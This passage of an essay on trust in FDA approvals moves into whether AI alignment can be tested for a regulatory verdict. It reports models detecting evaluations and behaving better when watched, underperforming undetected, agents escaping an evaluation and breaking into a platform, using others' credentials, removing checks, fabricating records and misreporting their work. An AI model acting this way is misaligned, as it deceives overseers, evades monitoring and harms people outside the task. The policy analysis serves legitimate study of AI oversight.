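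By the summer of 2021, many commentators expected full approval to persuade people who were still holding out. In June, 31% of unvaccinated adults told the health research organisation KFF that they would be more likely to get a vaccine if the FDA fully approved it. About 35% of adults were unvaccinated, so this was roughly 11% of all adults.

The increase that followed was much smaller. ABC News reported that the average number of Americans getting a first dose each day rose by about 17% in the week after the approval, from around 404,000 to 473,000. By late September, that average had fallen well below its level on the day of the approval. In KFF's September poll, 72% of adults had received at least one dose, up from 65% in June. Among people vaccinated since the start of June, 15% named full approval as a major reason, or about 1% of all adults. More than a third named the surge in cases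 caused by the Delta variant.

These figures don't isolate the effect of approval. First doses had been rising since July because of Delta, and some of the people KFF asked in September had got theirs before the approval. Approval may also have worked indirectly, since it can change what people do by changing what employers and insurers do, even if it persuades nobody. The day after the approval, the defense secretary ordered members of the armed forces to get vaccinated, and a soldier who obeyed might have given the order, rather than the approval, as his reason.

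There are good reasons why so few people did what they had told KFF they might. "More likely" is a weak commitment, and someone who doesn't want a vaccine may find the lack of full approval a respectable reason to give. KFF also found that two thirds of adults, including most of the unvaccinated, either thought the vaccines already had full approval or weren't sure. Announcing approval couldn't do much to persuade those who thought it had already happened. KFF itself suspected that people who cited the lack of approval were expressing a general worry about safety.

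The approval also added little new information. By August 2021 about 200 million Americans had received at least one dose, and anyone still undecided had eight months of other people's experience to go on. The people most inclined to believe the FDA had mostly acted on the emergency authorization. So the weak response in 2021 shows that a second verdict from the same agency does little to persuade people whom the first didn't convince, but it is poor evidence that approvals don't matter.

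### How far people trust the agency

Some people trust the FDA without knowing what it does. *Women’s Health Information-Seeking Experiences and Preferences for Health Communications on FDA-Regulated Products* (Abdelwadoud, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes focus groups that researchers, some of them from the agency, held in 2018 with 109 women around Baltimore and Washington. One participant, who had seen the agency's name all her life, said, "Do I know what the FDA is? No. But I trust it". Other women had doubts, citing recalls and other past mistakes, or thought the agency and the drug companies were much the same. The first woman's trust would survive almost anything the agency did, as long as its name kept appearing, so it could not be warranted trust in O'Neill's sense.

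This kind of trust has become less common. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies* (2026) reports that 74% of adults were confident in February 2024 that the FDA provides trustworthy information about public health, compared with 67% a year later and 62% in February 2026. The center's August survey (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found 59%. The overall fall since 2024 is larger than the margin of error, though the latest drop is within it. The share who were "very confident" fell from 23% in September 2024 to 11%.

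As commissioner, Marty Makary suggested that people were losing faith in medicine generally, and cited a study of declining trust in doctors and hospitals. The centre replied that most of this decline had happened during the pandemic. In its own surveys, people's confidence in their own doctors and nurses fell only from 88% in September 2024 to 87% in August 2026, so they seem to have lost trust in the agencies in particular.

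The public also distinguishes between health agencies' scientists and their leaders. In February 2026, 67% of respondents were confident in the career scientists at the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, but only 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the centre, told Scientific American that people seem to have noticed that the scientists might give different advice from their leaders. This distinction is hard to apply at the pharmacy, because the word "approved" doesn't indicate whether the scientists and leaders agreed.

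### The parties change places

*One Year In* (2026), a poll conducted that March and April by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 53% of adults trusted the FDA's recommendations for improving health, 13% "a great deal" and 40% "somewhat". The pollsters also asked whether the new leaders of the federal health agencies had made people trust those agencies more or less.

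| | Trust the FDA's recommendations | Trust the agencies more under new leaders | Trust them less |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53% | 26% | 50% |
| Republicans | 71% | 52% | 16% |
| Independents | 49% | 15% | 48% |
| Democrats | 37% | 5% | 85% |

NewsNation's *Public confidence in US health agencies declines, survey says* describes a KFF poll taken shortly before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025, when Democrats still trusted health institutions more than Republicans did. Overall, 53% of respondents trusted the FDA at least a fair amount to make accurate recommendations, down from 65% in June 2023. By KFF's measure, then, the agency had already lost a good deal of trust under President Biden. Annenberg, which asked a different question, found no such fall during 2024.

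KFF and the Harvard pollsters also worded their questions differently, so the two figures of 53% do not show that trust stayed the same, and nobody can calculate from them how much trust changed within each party. The Harvard pollsters had no earlier figure for the FDA. They had one for the CDC, in which Democrats' trust collapsed, but the CDC was at the centre of the fight over childhood vaccines and is a poor stand-in for a drug regulator.

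The timing suggests that many people were reacting to who was in charge. Annenberg's figure for the FDA had already dropped by February 2025, the month Kennedy took office, when the new leaders had made few decisions. A change of leaders doesn't justify trust in the agency's reliability rising in one party and falling in the other, because any change in how well the FDA tells good drugs from bad should move both parties' trust in the same direction.

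A fair objection is that the pollsters asked about recommendations "to improve health", which cover food and vaccines as well as drugs, and people with different values can reasonably disagree about those recommendations. Someone who wants the government to leave more decisions to families might welcome a change that someone else opposes. But whether a pill lowers blood pressure does not depend on anyone's values, and if distrust of the leadership spreads to that question too, patients will misjudge whether the pill works.

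### Departures since 2025

People of either party had real changes at the agency to consider. In March 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said drug reviewers would keep theirs, but others took early retirement or left. Peter Marks, who had run the centre for vaccines and biological products for almost a decade, resigned under pressure that month. His successor, Vinay Prasad, quit in July, returned in August and left for good the following spring. George Tidmarsh resigned as head of the drug centre in November 2025. The agency replaced him with Richard Pazdur, its long-serving head of cancer drugs, who decided to retire about three weeks later.

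In August 2026, three months after Makary left, Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a White House policy adviser, to succeed him. She was still awaiting confirmation in mid-November, when Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than a thousand vacancies and that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with.

None of this proves that the FDA now approves worse drugs, though the effects of a hurried or inexperienced review might not appear for years, as happened with Vioxx. When a regulator loses experienced reviewers and keeps changing its leaders, patients have some reason to trust its new approvals a little less, whichever party they vote for. They have much less reason to doubt a drug that the agency approved in 2015.

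### Whether approval still works as a signal

Two people can hear that the FDA has approved a new drug and draw different conclusions. One might believe that the agency approves 80% of good drugs and 10% of bad ones, so for her the approval multiplies the odds that the drug is good by eight. The other might believe that its leaders push doubtful drugs through, and that it approves 80% of good drugs and 40% of bad ones, so for him the approval only doubles the odds. (These figures are invented.) If the two belong to different parties and swap beliefs after the next election, at least one of them will be misreading the approval at any given time, even though the agency may have worked the same way throughout.

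Much of the system doesn't depend on what supporters of either party believe. The FDA's veto still makes companies run trials and discourages them from testing drugs they expect to fail. Patients also get most prescriptions from doctors, whose recommendations 89% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats trusted in the Harvard poll. A Democrat who distrusts the FDA's leaders will probably still take the blood pressure pill her doctor prescribes, and the polls contain no evidence that such patients have stopped.

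Approval has less influence where people decide for themselves and already disagree along party lines, as with vaccines. It could lose influence elsewhere if doctors also came to doubt the agency. Doctors would then have to judge the evidence for each new drug themselves, and the physicians who did worse than chance on three questions about approval seem badly prepared to do that.

### What better explanation would do

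Telling people how little approval guarantees might make them trust it less. Some loss of trust would be warranted among the 39% who thought the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs, but they might go too far and start to doubt good drugs as well.

A recent experiment is somewhat reassuring. The FDA has proposed that every prescription come with a one-page information sheet, but it would not require the sheet to include figures on benefits or risks. In *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, Krishnamurti, White and colleagues (2025) tested a version with figures added for mifepristone, a drug used for abortion and for managing miscarriages. They randomly assigned 311 people to receive the FDA's sheet, the sheet with figures or the manufacturer's longer leaflet.

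People who saw the figures understood more and thought better of the drug than those who saw the FDA's sheet. On a five-point scale, they rated the strength of the evidence at 4.41 versus 3.65, the drug's safety at 4.08 versus 3.72, and its effectiveness at 4.70 versus 4.00. The pattern was similar among people who said they would never use abortion medication, which is encouraging for such a divisive drug. However, the participants were paid volunteers who weren't making a real decision.

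Mifepristone works well, so accurate figures made it look good. A table showing three points out of 60 for Abilify would probably have the opposite effect. In the 2011 experiment, a short explanation also moved people away from the drugs with weaker evidence. These results suggest that explanation makes people more confident in well-tested drugs and less confident in poorly tested ones, as warranted trust requires.

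Neither experiment measured trust in the FDA itself, and explanation may do less to build that trust. The figures in a Drug Facts Box come from the agency's own reviews, so someone who thinks its leaders distorted the verdict to suit their politics can suspect them of distorting the figures too, however clear the table is. That person would need evidence from people the leaders did not choose, such as the recorded votes of an independent advisory committee, but the FDA no longer asks for such votes on most new drugs.

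## Whether AI alignment can be tested well enough for a verdict

However much people trusted a regulator of AI, its approvals would be worth little if its tests could not tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. The FDA can test drugs as well as it does partly because drugs, and the companies that make them, have features that suit testing. Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that approval regulation relies on and ask how far frontier AI meets them:

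| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule that stays the same | A model that its developer and many others can modify |
| Identifiable firms | A sponsor submits each application | A few well-known developers, but many other firms that adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | Harms that may never have happened before |
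| Observable testing and development | Trials involve hospitals, funders and outside statisticians | Developers can test in private, though large training runs use enough computing power for outsiders to detect |
| Enforceable rules | Insurers and doctors make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Developers could hide a model or work in another country |

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles. The other, which they think may matter more, is the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI. A drug reviewer knows to look for liver damage and roughly how often to expect it. People who test AI models look mainly for dangers that someone has already imagined. Regulators ran stress tests in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

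Carpenter and Ezell insist that none of this is an "impossibility result". Drug regulation took most of a century to develop and depended on concurrent advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI testing could improve in the same way. They also see a danger in waiting for that, because the worst harms from AI might be hard to undo.

### What an approval would certify

The FDA approves a drug for a particular indication, so doctors know which disease and patients the verdict covers. The word "aligned" has no such limits. A model might serve the aims of its user, the company that built it or the wider public, and those aims conflict when a user asks for help with fraud. It might also behave well when it can only write text but badly when it can run programs and log in to other computers. A regulator would have to specify whose aims the model should serve, in which uses and with which tools.

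A narrow claim might be that a model doing a specified kind of programming task with specified tools stays within the access its user has authorised at least 9,999 times in 10,000. Testers could write down the limits before each task and check whether the model crossed them. The general claim that the model is aligned covers situations no tester has created, including some where the model has more power than a tester would dare to give it. If a regulator certified the narrow claim, many people would probably think it had certified the general one, just as many Americans believe the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs.

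Even the narrow claim can mislead if it doesn't specify the kind of task. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

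The UK government's AI Security Institute got what looks like the opposite result when it tested Astra before release in simulated cybersecurity work. It counted how often the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated targets after being told that anything not listed was out of scope.

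Both results may be right. The tasks were different, the institute ran its tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. The institute also warned that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. But a certificate that Astra "stays within authorised scope" better than Sol would have misled anyone planning to use Astra for security work.

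Doing better than Sol would not show that Astra is safe enough. A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still do more damage. Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos Preview as the "best-aligned model" it had released by a wide margin, and also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's own assessment. If a model misbehaves half as often but people give it four times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles. Each incident may also be worse, because a more capable model can do more harm.

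### Ten million tasks a day

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without exceeding its authority. By the rule of three, testers could say with 95% confidence only that it fails at most once in 1,000 tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. With 54,000 test tasks and no failures, the upper limit would still be about 560 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day with 95% confidence, testers would need 30 million test tasks without a failure.

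Sample size is a smaller obstacle for testing AI than for testing drugs, at least for routine tasks. Testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and for many tasks they can do so without endangering anyone. They can also put the same model in the same situation twice with one detail changed, whereas a drug company has to compare different patients.

The rule of three also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that somebody would notice a failure. A model that misreports what it has done makes failures harder to count. Failures may also cluster. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, the cases will usually be scattered, but thousands of copies of a model could all respond badly to the same new situation at once.

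Testing that costs little creates the same problem for AI as for drugs, because a company can keep testing until it gets a good result. An AI developer can also change the product until it passes. Training a model on its failures is a sensible way to improve it, but if the training uses the regulator's tests, a later pass is weak evidence of how the model will perform on other tasks. OpenAI lists this problem, called contamination, among the ways an evaluation can go wrong, since a model may score too well if the tasks, or something close to them, appeared in its training data. A regulator would therefore have to keep some tests secret.

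### When the product can recognise the test

An AI model may detect from clues in a test that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Investigators in drug trials blind patients and doctors to guard against a similar problem, but they don't have to guard against it in the drug itself.

*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers built situations that gave models a reason to act covertly, and tried a form of training intended to stop them. Covert actions fell substantially, but the researchers warned that the field was not ready for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning nobody can read. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*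 that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment if misaligned models can recognise the test and behave well during it. To use invented figures, suppose aligned models pass 90% of the time, and misaligned models that don't recognise the test pass 10% of the time. If misaligned models never recognise it, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine. If they recognise it half the time, and always pass when they do, they pass 55% of the time overall, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. If they recognise it 90% of the time, they pass 91% of the time, and a pass is no evidence of alignment.

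If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind would not help, because it will probably recognise those too. The extra tests would give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested, but the verdict depends on how it behaves in use. A second drug trial has the same problem if it shares the first one's flaw.

Newer models seem more prone to evaluation awareness. Anthropic tried to measure it in Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from late 2026, by examining the model's internal activity during an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

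cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a fair objection. If the model merely remarked that a situation looked artificial and then did what it would have done anyway, the 43% would matter very little. If it refrained from sabotage, the audit would have missed the thing it was looking for.

One outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple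 of days and calls it very tentative.

Older models can also respond to being watched. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study that measured how often ten older models followed a rule when told their answers might be monitored and when told they would not be. The two rates differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

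#### Models that do worse in tests

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that awareness of being tested can make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations during real use. The test measured whether a model heeded warnings it came across while working, and all six did worse in the test than in real use.

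Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57 to 84% of test runs, but in only 5 to 24% of real cases. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the text, presumably because it treated a genuine warning as a trick.

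An experiment supported this explanation. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose moved their scores substantially in one direction, and telling them a false purpose moved the scores substantially in the other. The researchers caution that they could match test situations to real ones only roughly, and that they tested only six models.

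Those models are safer than the test suggested, but a test that understates one model's safety by 10 points and another's by 37 cannot even rank the two reliably. A regulator also cannot assume that the test will understate the next model's safety, since peralice's result points the other way.

Testers can measure the gap by telling a model in half the runs that it is being tested, or by comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A pass is stronger evidence if the model behaves the same way in both conditions. The comparison may still miss part of the effect, because a model may recognise a test without being told. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company is trying to make its tests more realistic, but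 does not think this is enough.

A test that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI has found that more capable models more easily spot invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them. A regulator would therefore have to keep rebuilding its alignment tests, whereas it could use the same kind of blood pressure trial for decades.

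### A product that keeps changing

A drug sold years after its trials is still the molecule they tested, but a developer may update an AI model within weeks. Customers can also connect the model to new tools or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter a model's behaviour and risks, so a regulator has to decide which changes create a new product that needs a new approval.

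Even a single version of a model may not always behave the same way. OpenAI has trained Astra so that it can be made more cautious with users the company considers potentially high risk. An approval would therefore have to cover the settings and safeguards as well as the model.

Constant change also makes it harder to learn from experience. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same substance. If a thousand companies have each modified a model, an accident at one may reveal a fault in the original, or only in that company's version. If the regulator required full testing after every change, many improvements, including safety improvements, would arrive too late to be useful. If it exempted small changes, it would need a way to tell which changes were small. Version numbers are a poor guide, as OpenAI discovered with the successor to Astra.

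### Harm before the product is on sale

A drug that a company abandons goes unused, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved more than a thousand agents. According to Kumari, they had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it.

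A regulator that examined models just before release would have come too late, because the agents were still in testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen models get out of their isolated environments. The UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, including attempts to create fake online identities.

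The FDA can put a hold on human trials before they start, so its oversight of a drug begins before the approval decision. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI, would likewise require permission before training. The developer would have to estimate how the model's abilities would grow during training and show that its safety and security measures were in place. A regulator would then monitor the training and decide separately whether to authorise release.

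OpenAI set up its own gates after the break-in. It paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, and it reports that it held back a larger training run until 28 August. It also began to require an alignment evaluation before its staff could use a new model. An agent still escaped later through a gap in the company's network restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and OpenAI again halted similar work.

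An early gate has its own weakness, because the regulator must decide before there is a finished model to test. Animal studies give a drug regulator some evidence about the same molecule. The closest equivalent for an AI model is evidence from smaller models or unfinished versions, and *Certified Safe* warns that new abilities can appear suddenly during training. The decision would therefore have to depend more on whether the developer could contain a badly behaved model than on whether the model was aligned.

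### GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these difficulties, alignment tests have stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

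GPT-6.1's failure is a problem for sceptics about testing, because it would have passed if models could always recognise tests and hide their faults. The invented figures above also suggest that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a failure less than the evidence from a pass. If misaligned models recognise the test half the time, they fail it 45% of the time, while aligned ones fail 10% of the time. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that a model is misaligned by 4.5, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is aligned by only 1.6. Tests that are too weak to certify a model can still be good enough to reject one. Hsu and Arnesen's result is a reason for some care, since a model may also fail because it has misunderstood the test.

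As with thalidomide, a single correct refusal doesn't show how many bad products get approved. OpenAI also chose the tests, set the passing standard and made the decision, all while its agents' break-ins were in the news. It might have been less strict without that coverage.

The case also shows why a passing standard is hard to set. According to Digital Trends, GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at finishing tasks instead of giving up partway, and Jain said it is difficult to make a model persist through obstacles while staying within its limits. A model that asked permission at every step would pass a test of whether it stays within its limits, but it would be almost useless. A regulator would have to weigh the lost usefulness against the harm from overstepping, as the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects.

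OpenAI will keep the underlying model and look for the cause of the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use training that rewards correct behaviour. If the next version passes, outsiders will want to know whether it has become more honest or only better at the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI could help settle this by testing that version on situations not used in training.

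### Looking inside the model

Since behaviour in a test may be misleading, researchers also examine what happens inside a model. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from the model's internal activity that it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Behaviour alone could not have distinguished knowing transgression from an innocent mistake, and the two need different remedies.

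An internal sign of deception resembles a surrogate endpoint, and it could mislead a regulator as irregular heartbeats once misled doctors. Before relying on it, a regulator would need evidence that models with the sign deceive people in real use and that models without it do not. The regulator would also need access to the model's internals, which developers are reluctant to give.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is easier to read than their internal activity, but it is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to underperform on purpose, Astra could do so without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that in most of these tests it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that Astra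 hid messages in ordinary text. Still, if a model can evade a monitor when told to, the monitor might also miss a model that does so without being told.

### Alignment audits

A fixed set of tests helps compare models, but an audit searches for failures nobody listed in advance. OpenAI gives some AI agents a large amount of computing power and has them look for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user.

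Auditors can deliberately search for the conditions most likely to make an AI system fail, whereas doctors running a clinical trial are not allowed to search for the treatment conditions most likely to injure a patient. Audits also reduce the dependence on human imagination that worries Carpenter and Ezell. But because auditors look for the worst cases, finding a failure does not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

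An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. It might mean that the model is aligned or that the auditors are not very good. A regulator could test the auditors by giving them models with deliberately planted faults. If they found 95 out of 100, a clean audit would be fairly strong evidence against faults of that kind. If they found 30, it would be weak evidence. Drug reviewers do something similar when they check a trial's power, which is the probability that it would detect a real effect of a given size. But planted faults might be easier to find than natural ones, especially in a model that recognised it was being audited.

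### Safety cases

No single method seems strong enough to support a verdict, so a regulator would have to combine several. One way is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can challenge any step.

Suppose the claim is that a programming agent will hardly ever damage computers outside the company that uses it. The developer might argue from tests that the agent tries to exceed its authority at most once in 1,000 tasks, that a monitor catches 99% of these attempts, and that the isolated environment stops 99% of the rest. If the three layers fail independently, the chance of damage is

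1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

per task. At ten million tasks a day, the agent would make 10,000 attempts, of which 100 would get past the monitor and about one would escape. The 3,000 clean tests that looked so inadequate now contribute to a much stronger conclusion. (These figures are again invented.)

The weak assumption here is that the monitor and the isolated environment fail independently. A capable model might attempt something forbidden mainly when it judged that the monitor would miss it, or the skill that gets it past the monitor might also get it out of the environment. If the environment stopped none of the attempts that the monitor missed, there would be 100 escapes a day. The break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's findings about monitoring are both reasons to doubt that the two safeguards fail independently.

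A safety case like this one also certifies only that the model is safe in a particular setup, not that it is aligned. Most of the protection comes from the monitor and the isolation, so the approval would lapse if a customer ran the model without them. Certifying the setup may be reasonable, provided that people understand this limit, because a combination can be safe even if its parts would not be safe alone, as with a good pilot and a good autopilot on an aeroplane.

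*Certified Safe* proposes a similar structure. While a model was in training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. The proposal acknowledges two difficulties. The list of requirements has to be complete, because a danger left off it would not be tested, and the experiments have to test each requirement reliably.

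Anthropic already publishes assessments of the risk its models pose, which partly serve this purpose. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company deserves credit for raising its estimate, but neither "low" nor "very low" is a number, so an outsider can't check the estimate against what happens later. A regulator could ask for predictions that events can prove wrong, such as how many times a month a model will exceed its authority.

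### Staged release

Developers now release some models in stages, much as drug trials expand from phase to phase. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days. It restricted Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

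This approach avoids some of the problems with testing. The tasks are real, and in Hsu and Arnesen's study, models mentioned that they were being evaluated much less often in real use than in tests. If a model completed a million closely monitored tasks without a serious failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be three in a million by the rule of three, or 30 failures a day at ten million tasks a day. OpenAI also monitors every use of Astra with access to tools, so it could in principle notice some kinds of harm within days. With Vioxx, the placebo-controlled trial that settled the question of heart risk ended more than five years after the FDA approved the drug.

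For staged release to work like the phases of a drug trial, someone would have to decide in advance how long each stage should last and what result would prevent the next. A few days is very short compared with the years a drug spends in trials. Stages are also better at revealing common failures than rare ones, and early users may not resemble later ones. Trusted organisations with good security are the least likely to reveal how a model would behave with a careless customer or a criminal.

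Staged release can also fail in a way that has no parallel in medicine. A misaligned model might behave well while it had little power and people were watching closely, and misbehave only once it had more power and less oversight. Evidence from the early stages would then be a poor guide to the last. A regulator could reduce this risk by expanding the model's access gradually and keeping the monitoring in place, but its approval would cover only those conditions, much as the FDA approves a drug for a specific indication.

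## Who could issue an alignment verdict that the public would believe

An approval that covered an AI model only under certain conditions would help people who believed the body that issued it. Neither the United States nor Europe has a body that approves frontier models before release. Lawyers, scientists and heads of AI companies have proposed one since at least 2017, but they disagree about what it should approve and on what evidence.

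### Proposals since 2017

In "An FDA for Algorithms", an early proposal from 2017, the lawyer Andrew Tutt called for a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his comparison of complex drugs to "black-box algorithms". A trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why, so a regulator might be able to test an algorithm without fully understanding it.

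At the 2023 Senate hearing, Gary Marcus asked for a safety review before companies released a system widely, and for an agency that would monitor the system afterwards and could recall it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed at the same hearing an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Models would have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether they could copy themselves, and independent experts would check the results. These tests would measure what a model could do, but alignment also depends on what it would try to do, which is harder to test.

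*Certified Safe* proposes certifying AI models in the way that regulators certify aircraft. A federal regulator would review every AI model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power. It would approve the model based on the results of agreed experiments, and issue a card stating the conditions under which the developer could legally deploy it. The proposal cites two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, a count made before the collision over Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. Engineers also know much more about why aeroplanes crash than anyone knows about why AI models misbehave.

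The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It thinks FDA-style testing best suits particular applications, because a regulator can check a product with one purpose for benefits as well as harms. It doubts that anyone could list in advance the possible harms of the general-purpose models underneath. This division is sensible for many risks but fits alignment less well, because a thousand separate reviews of products that use the same model might each miss a hidden fault in it.

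In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, renewed the call for an FDA-style system. His main demand, which Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports he made on a podcast, is that companies should have to prove to a federal regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. The regulator could then refuse a model without first proving it dangerous. Hinton estimated that convincing the FDA about a drug takes about $1 billion worth of work and called this "the very least we should have for AI". He did not specify the tests, and Financial Express notes that lawmakers and regulators would have to settle the rules.

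### Delay, competition and developers abroad

The policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call AI licensing a "recipe for technological stagnation". Peltzman made a similar complaint about the 1962 drug law, and the loss from a delayed AI system would be as hard to see as the loss from a delayed drug. Javorsky, who supports approval, concedes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. She blames regulators' caution for part of the decline, but companies had also developed many of the easier drugs first, so the figure doesn't show how much regulation contributed.

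Javorsky replies that before the FDA, a company that paid for proper tests fell behind competitors that didn't, and that once every company had to test its drugs, they competed to make better ones. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in frontier AI development, so she is not neutral about the harms of delay. But her argument applies to AI companies, several of whose leaders said in September 2026 that the industry should slow down.

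A deadline is one way to limit delay. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

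That makes sixty days, the same period as in the 1938 drug law. Approval by default protects companies from a slow agency, but an agency with too few examiners will let models through unexamined. An AI examiner would need Kelsey's power to restart the clock when the evidence was incomplete. Otherwise, a developer could gain by submitting its evidence late.

Another objection is that the largest companies would welcome rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them a "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The AI Now Institute has a similar worry about a licensing scheme that Microsoft lobbied for. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*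 (2026) reports that President Trump objected in September that the rules company leaders wanted would bankrupt them, which conflicts with Ferguson's warning if both men mean the same rules.

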